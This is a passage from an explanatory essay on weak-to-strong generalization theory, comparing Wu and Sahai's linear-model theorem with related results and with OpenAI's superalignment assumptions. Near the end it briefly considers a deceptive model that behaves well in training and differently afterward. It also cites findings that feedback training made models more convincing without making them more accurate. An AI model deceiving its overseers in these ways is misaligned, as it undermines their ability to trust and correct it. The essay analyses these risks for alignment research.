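If a teacher's error is 0.1, its student's error can be as low as about 0.009. The minimum is 0.19 for a teacher error of 0.5 and about 0.90 for 0.99. For good teachers, the minimum is roughly the square of the teacher's error. By this measure, a good teacher can have a far better student, but a very poor one cannot. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that students in one such model can achieve this squared rate, with the gain depending on when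 training stops. If training never stopped, Medvedev and colleagues' student would eventually mimic its teacher.

Wu and Sahai instead measure the share of answers with the right sign. In the worked example's successful case, with u = 1.2, their formulas imply that survival shrinks like n^−0.275 and contamination like n^−0.3, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both tend to zero, so the student's scores do too. The right answers are +1 and −1, so its squared error approaches 1, the same as for a model that always outputs zero. But contamination shrinks slightly faster than survival, so the signs become correct. This improvement is extremely slow, because the ratio of survival to contamination grows like n^0.025. Multiplying that ratio by ten would take 10^40 times as much data.

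Medvedev and colleagues' condition also allows a student to get the signs right. If a teacher has a squared error of 0.99 and the student's output is always exactly 1% of the right answer, the student satisfies shrinkage optimality and has a squared error of about 0.98, but it gets every sign right. The student in Wu and Sahai's theorem also gives correct answers with almost no confidence. Medvedev and colleagues' limit therefore applies to squared error, not to yes-or-no accuracy, so both results can be true.

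Even for accuracy, the teacher's labels must be better than random guesses. Wu and Sahai note that someone guessing at random on m questions will usually score within about 1/√m of 50%, and the teacher's edge over 50% has to be larger than that. In the worked example with n = 10,000, the formulas give the teacher an accuracy of roughly 54%, ignoring constants. With 63,000 pseudolabels, luck alone would account for about 0.4 of a percentage point. So although each label is almost random, the teacher's edge over the whole set is about ten times what luck would produce.

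## What the authors claim, and what the linear model leaves out

Wu and Sahai claim less for their theorem than a phrase like "near-perfect accuracy" might suggest. Alignment motivates their work, but their question is whether weak-to-strong generalization provably happens in some "simple, concrete theoretical setting," and they call their model stylized.

They also report support from an OpenAI Superalignment grant. Wu's CV lists the grant as $150,000, awarded in April 2024. That amount matches the one-year graduate student fellowship in OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which was half stipend and half funding for computing and research. OpenAI therefore helped pay for a theory of its own finding, though readers can check the proofs themselves.

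The explanation of the result in the same CV is that "ground-truth concepts are more easily learnable than incorrect concepts" for a student with strong representations. This claim is about learning and doesn't address whether superalignment will succeed. Wu and Sahai have since worked with Shreyas Kapur and Stuart Russell on real language models, where they found a less encouraging result: finetuning on synthetic mistakes does not teach models to correct their own errors reliably, even when the training data include perfect solutions.

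### From a linear model to a language model

Wu and Sahai give two reasons why a linear model might describe a real one. The first is that finetuning often changes a large model's weights very little, so the change in output is roughly the sum of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to that weight. The sensitivities then act as fixed features, and finetuning acts like training a linear classifier on them. The second is that researchers often train linear probes, which are linear classifiers on a frozen model's activations.

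The theorem fits small-change finetuning better than it fits probing. Small-change finetuning has one feature per weight, so it has billions of features, far more than the number of pseudolabels. A probe has only as many features as the layer it reads, so pseudolabels can easily outnumber them.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* relies on the same two links and tests them. Its linear theory yields a measure of the overlap between what a teacher fails to represent and what its student represents prominently. This measure tracked how well students did in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models, including experiments that finetuned entire models.

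Wu and Sahai hold the features fixed, so their theorem cannot describe gains that come from improving the features. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained linear probes on the strong model's final activations with true labels and got an average accuracy of 72%. Full finetuning on true labels reached 82%, so the right answer was not completely linear in those features. When the team first finetuned the model on the weak teacher's labels and then trained a probe with true labels, accuracy rose to 78%, apparently because finetuning on the flawed labels had improved the features.

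This also helps explain why OpenAI's students mostly scored between their teachers and the ceiling, with no sudden jump to near-perfect accuracy. The jump in the theorem occurs only in the limit of infinite data, and if the true relationship is not quite linear in the features, a linear student can't reach 100% accuracy with any amount of data.

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) prove that plain finetuning has limited benefits, a result that Wu and Sahai contrast with their own. Somerstep and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. The teacher demonstrates the right concept, but badly. In their example, the small model Falcon 7B answers questions in the voice of a pirate but gets the facts wrong.

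Their student starts from its own pretrained behaviour and moves part of the way towards the teacher's. Both behaviours are biased, partly in the same direction, so no mix of the two can remove the bias completely. If each has a squared bias of 0.4, the student's error cannot go below 0.2.

The disagreement probably comes from the inputs. In Wu and Sahai's model, the truth has a large advantage over the teacher's errors. It has none in Somerstep and colleagues' model, because they draw inputs uniformly from a cube, where every direction has the same variance.

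Somerstep and colleagues' remedy is to put some of the teacher's answers in a prompt and have the strong model write better labels. With this method, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate voice and correctly named Paul Newman as the star of *The Left Handed Gun*. But Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues found in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that neither plain training nor this kind of relabelling can remove all of the error.

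### When the teacher's mistakes are systematic

Wu and Sahai's teacher learned from correct labels, and it makes mistakes because it had too few of them. Its rule puts some weight on the true direction and spreads the rest over very many ordinary directions. The wrong favoured directions also get a little weight by chance. In the worked example with n = 10,000, their combined weight is roughly a tenth of the weight on the true direction, and this fraction shrinks as n grows.

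OpenAI's teachers also learned from true labels. People judging a superhuman model's work would not have that kind of training, because nobody could give them the right answers. Their mistakes might also follow a pattern. A reviewer might prefer answers that sound confident or match the reviewer's own views, and collecting more labels from that reviewer would not average the preference away.

The formulas in Wu and Sahai's appendix show what one such mistake would do. The following example does not come from their paper. Suppose the teacher's score has a total variance of 1. It has a weight of 0.1 on the truth and 0.3 on one wrong direction, which the student favours as strongly as the truth. The rest is spread thinly over ordinary directions. This teacher is right about 53% of the time.

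As pseudolabels accumulate, the student filters out the thinly spread part, just as in the theorem. But the signal along the wrong direction grows in proportion to the number of labels, and so does the true signal, so the wrong one stays three times as large. The ratio of survival to contamination tends to 0.1/0.3, and

accuracy → 1/2 + arctan(1/3) / π ≈ 60%

Adding more labels does not help. If they became so plentiful that the student copied its teacher outright, accuracy would fall back towards 53%.

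The size of the systematic error greatly affects the student but doesn't change the teacher's accuracy. Each teacher in this table has a weight of 0.1 on the truth and is right 53% of the time.

| Teacher's weight on the wrong direction | Student's accuracy in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 60% |

A student would do better if its features gave the truth more variance than the error. With ten times as much variance, the student in the last row would reach about 91%.

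Li and Cai (2026) prove a similar result for squared error in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In their main case, the student inherits in full any teacher error that it can represent, however small, and filters out the rest. They describe two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

### Is the truth a favoured direction?

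So a lot depends on how prominent the truth is inside a language model compared with the things people get wrong. The evidence so far is not very reassuring. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for drawing correct answers out of Llama 3.1 models using either no labels or labels from a much easier task. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one at random. The mark could be a note that a character agreed with the solution, extra punctuation or a change of tense. The more prominent the mark was to the model, the worse the methods performed, and they performed worst when the mark was the character's agreement.

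They also used statements from a fact-checking website. Most methods picked up political leaning, whether the prompt asked about that or about factual accuracy.

None of these methods involves a weak teacher. The theorem also requires only that the truth be one of the favoured directions, not the most prominent, and a rival direction does lasting harm only if the teacher's labels are correlated with it. Human teachers' labels might well be. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

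Some of what people want may not be prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a deliberately hopeless task, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. Without labels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A teacher's labels would at least contain a hint. But in Wu and Sahai's model, a student learning from a near-random teacher would miss a truth that lay along an ordinary direction, where the true signal would be about 160 times weaker in the worked example with n = 10,000.

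The theorem also assumes that the student sees the same kind of input in training and in use. In practice, people would probably label the cases they can judge and hope that the student does well on the rest. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with chess puzzles and correct labels. They finetuned models only on puzzles rated below a difficulty cutoff, using cutoffs between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as they had without finetuning, or slightly worse. Correct labels may therefore not be enough if they cover only the easy cases.

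### OpenAI's list of differences and assumptions

Burns and colleagues described two main differences between their experiments and superalignment and listed further assumptions that a plan based on the method would need. The table compares the most relevant of these with the theorem.

| OpenAI's difference or assumption | Wu and Sahai's theorem |
|---|---|
| Superhuman models may find it easy to imitate people | Addresses it in part: the student is able to copy, but the teacher's rule is hard to find |
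| Pretraining data may have leaked the knowledge under test | Silent on where features come from |
| The base model is not deceptive | Silent |
| What the student learns is robust to optimization, or doesn't need to be | Silent: the theorem covers only randomly drawn inputs |
| Concepts such as honesty are natural to the model | Assumes it |

Nothing in the theorem makes the student especially likely to represent its teacher's rule. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, however, is likely to represent human opinion prominently, because pretraining largely rewards predicting what a person would say. That would put the model closer to the weak imitation that Wu and Sahai expect than to the case they solved. Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic for the same reason.

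The leakage problem is that language models have probably seen many of the test tasks during pretraining, at least indirectly. For example, simple science questions like those OpenAI used are common online. Superhuman knowledge would not be online, so a model would have to develop it in some other way, and it might be harder to draw out.

The AlexNet image experiment described earlier is the best evidence that leakage does not explain everything. Its students used features from DINO models, which were pretrained without category labels, yet both outperformed AlexNet. Latent knowledge could therefore still be elicited, though more of it went unused in the stronger model, which reached 74.9% accuracy with true labels compared with 63.7% for the other. People also classify photographs easily, so the experiment does not show that latent superhuman knowledge would be as accessible.

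The theorem does not cover deception. The student is a fixed linear rule with no goals, and it treats new inputs exactly as it treats training inputs. A deceptive model could behave well during training and differently afterwards. OpenAI's plan assumes that a base model would not do this, and Wu and Sahai's mathematics is not evidence for or against that assumption.

The theorem's formulas are discouraging on robustness. Burns and colleagues hoped developers could turn what a student had learned into a reward model and train another system to score highly on it. That system would search for high-scoring inputs, but the theorem guarantees accuracy only on inputs drawn at random.

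In the worked example with n = 10,000 and 63,000 pseudolabels, the part of the student's weights that is unrelated to the truth is about ten times as large as the part that is related, ignoring constants. This does little harm on random inputs, because their values vary much more along the true direction. But a system that could change an input's features freely, up to some total amount, would get the highest score by pushing almost entirely along directions unrelated to the truth. The imbalance in the weights gets worse as n grows, even while accuracy on random inputs approaches 100%. This is an inference from the formulas, and a system that can only write text has less freedom than that.

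OpenAI's assumption about natural concepts is similar to the theorem's assumption that the truth lies along a favoured direction, but it is stronger. A concept such as honesty would have to extend to situations that people do not understand, in a way they would endorse if they did. The theorem does not have to address how the truth extends to new situations, because the truth is the same direction everywhere.

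### What a minimal model can do

Much of this criticism has a good answer, because a minimal model leaves things out on purpose and a single artificial example is enough to show that something is possible. Wu and Sahai proved that, contrary to what one might expect, a student able to reproduce a near-random teacher need not end up near-random too.

A simple model also makes it easier to isolate one cause, such as how much more the truth stands out for the student than for the teacher. Changing only that in GPT-4 would be very hard.

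The reply does not settle how often the right conditions hold in real models. Finding out requires measuring those conditions, preferably without true labels. The overlap measure in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does not use true labels, and it predicted trends well across the models in the paper's experiments.

Li and Cai show that no such measure can work in every case. They construct two situations with identical unlabelled data, teachers and students that differ only in the true labels. In the first, a student has a squared error of 4.25, worse than its teacher's 3.25. In the second, the same student has an error of 8.25, better than the same teacher's 11.25. Without the true labels, nobody could tell which situation they were in.

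But little information is missing. For a single teacher, Li and Cai's formula for the student's gain has only one unknown number, which can be estimated from a sample of true labels. The number of true labels needed to choose between several teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how their students differ, not on the number of features. Human supervisors would therefore need to be sure of the answers to some cases from the same kind of work, though perhaps far fewer cases than it would take to train the model.
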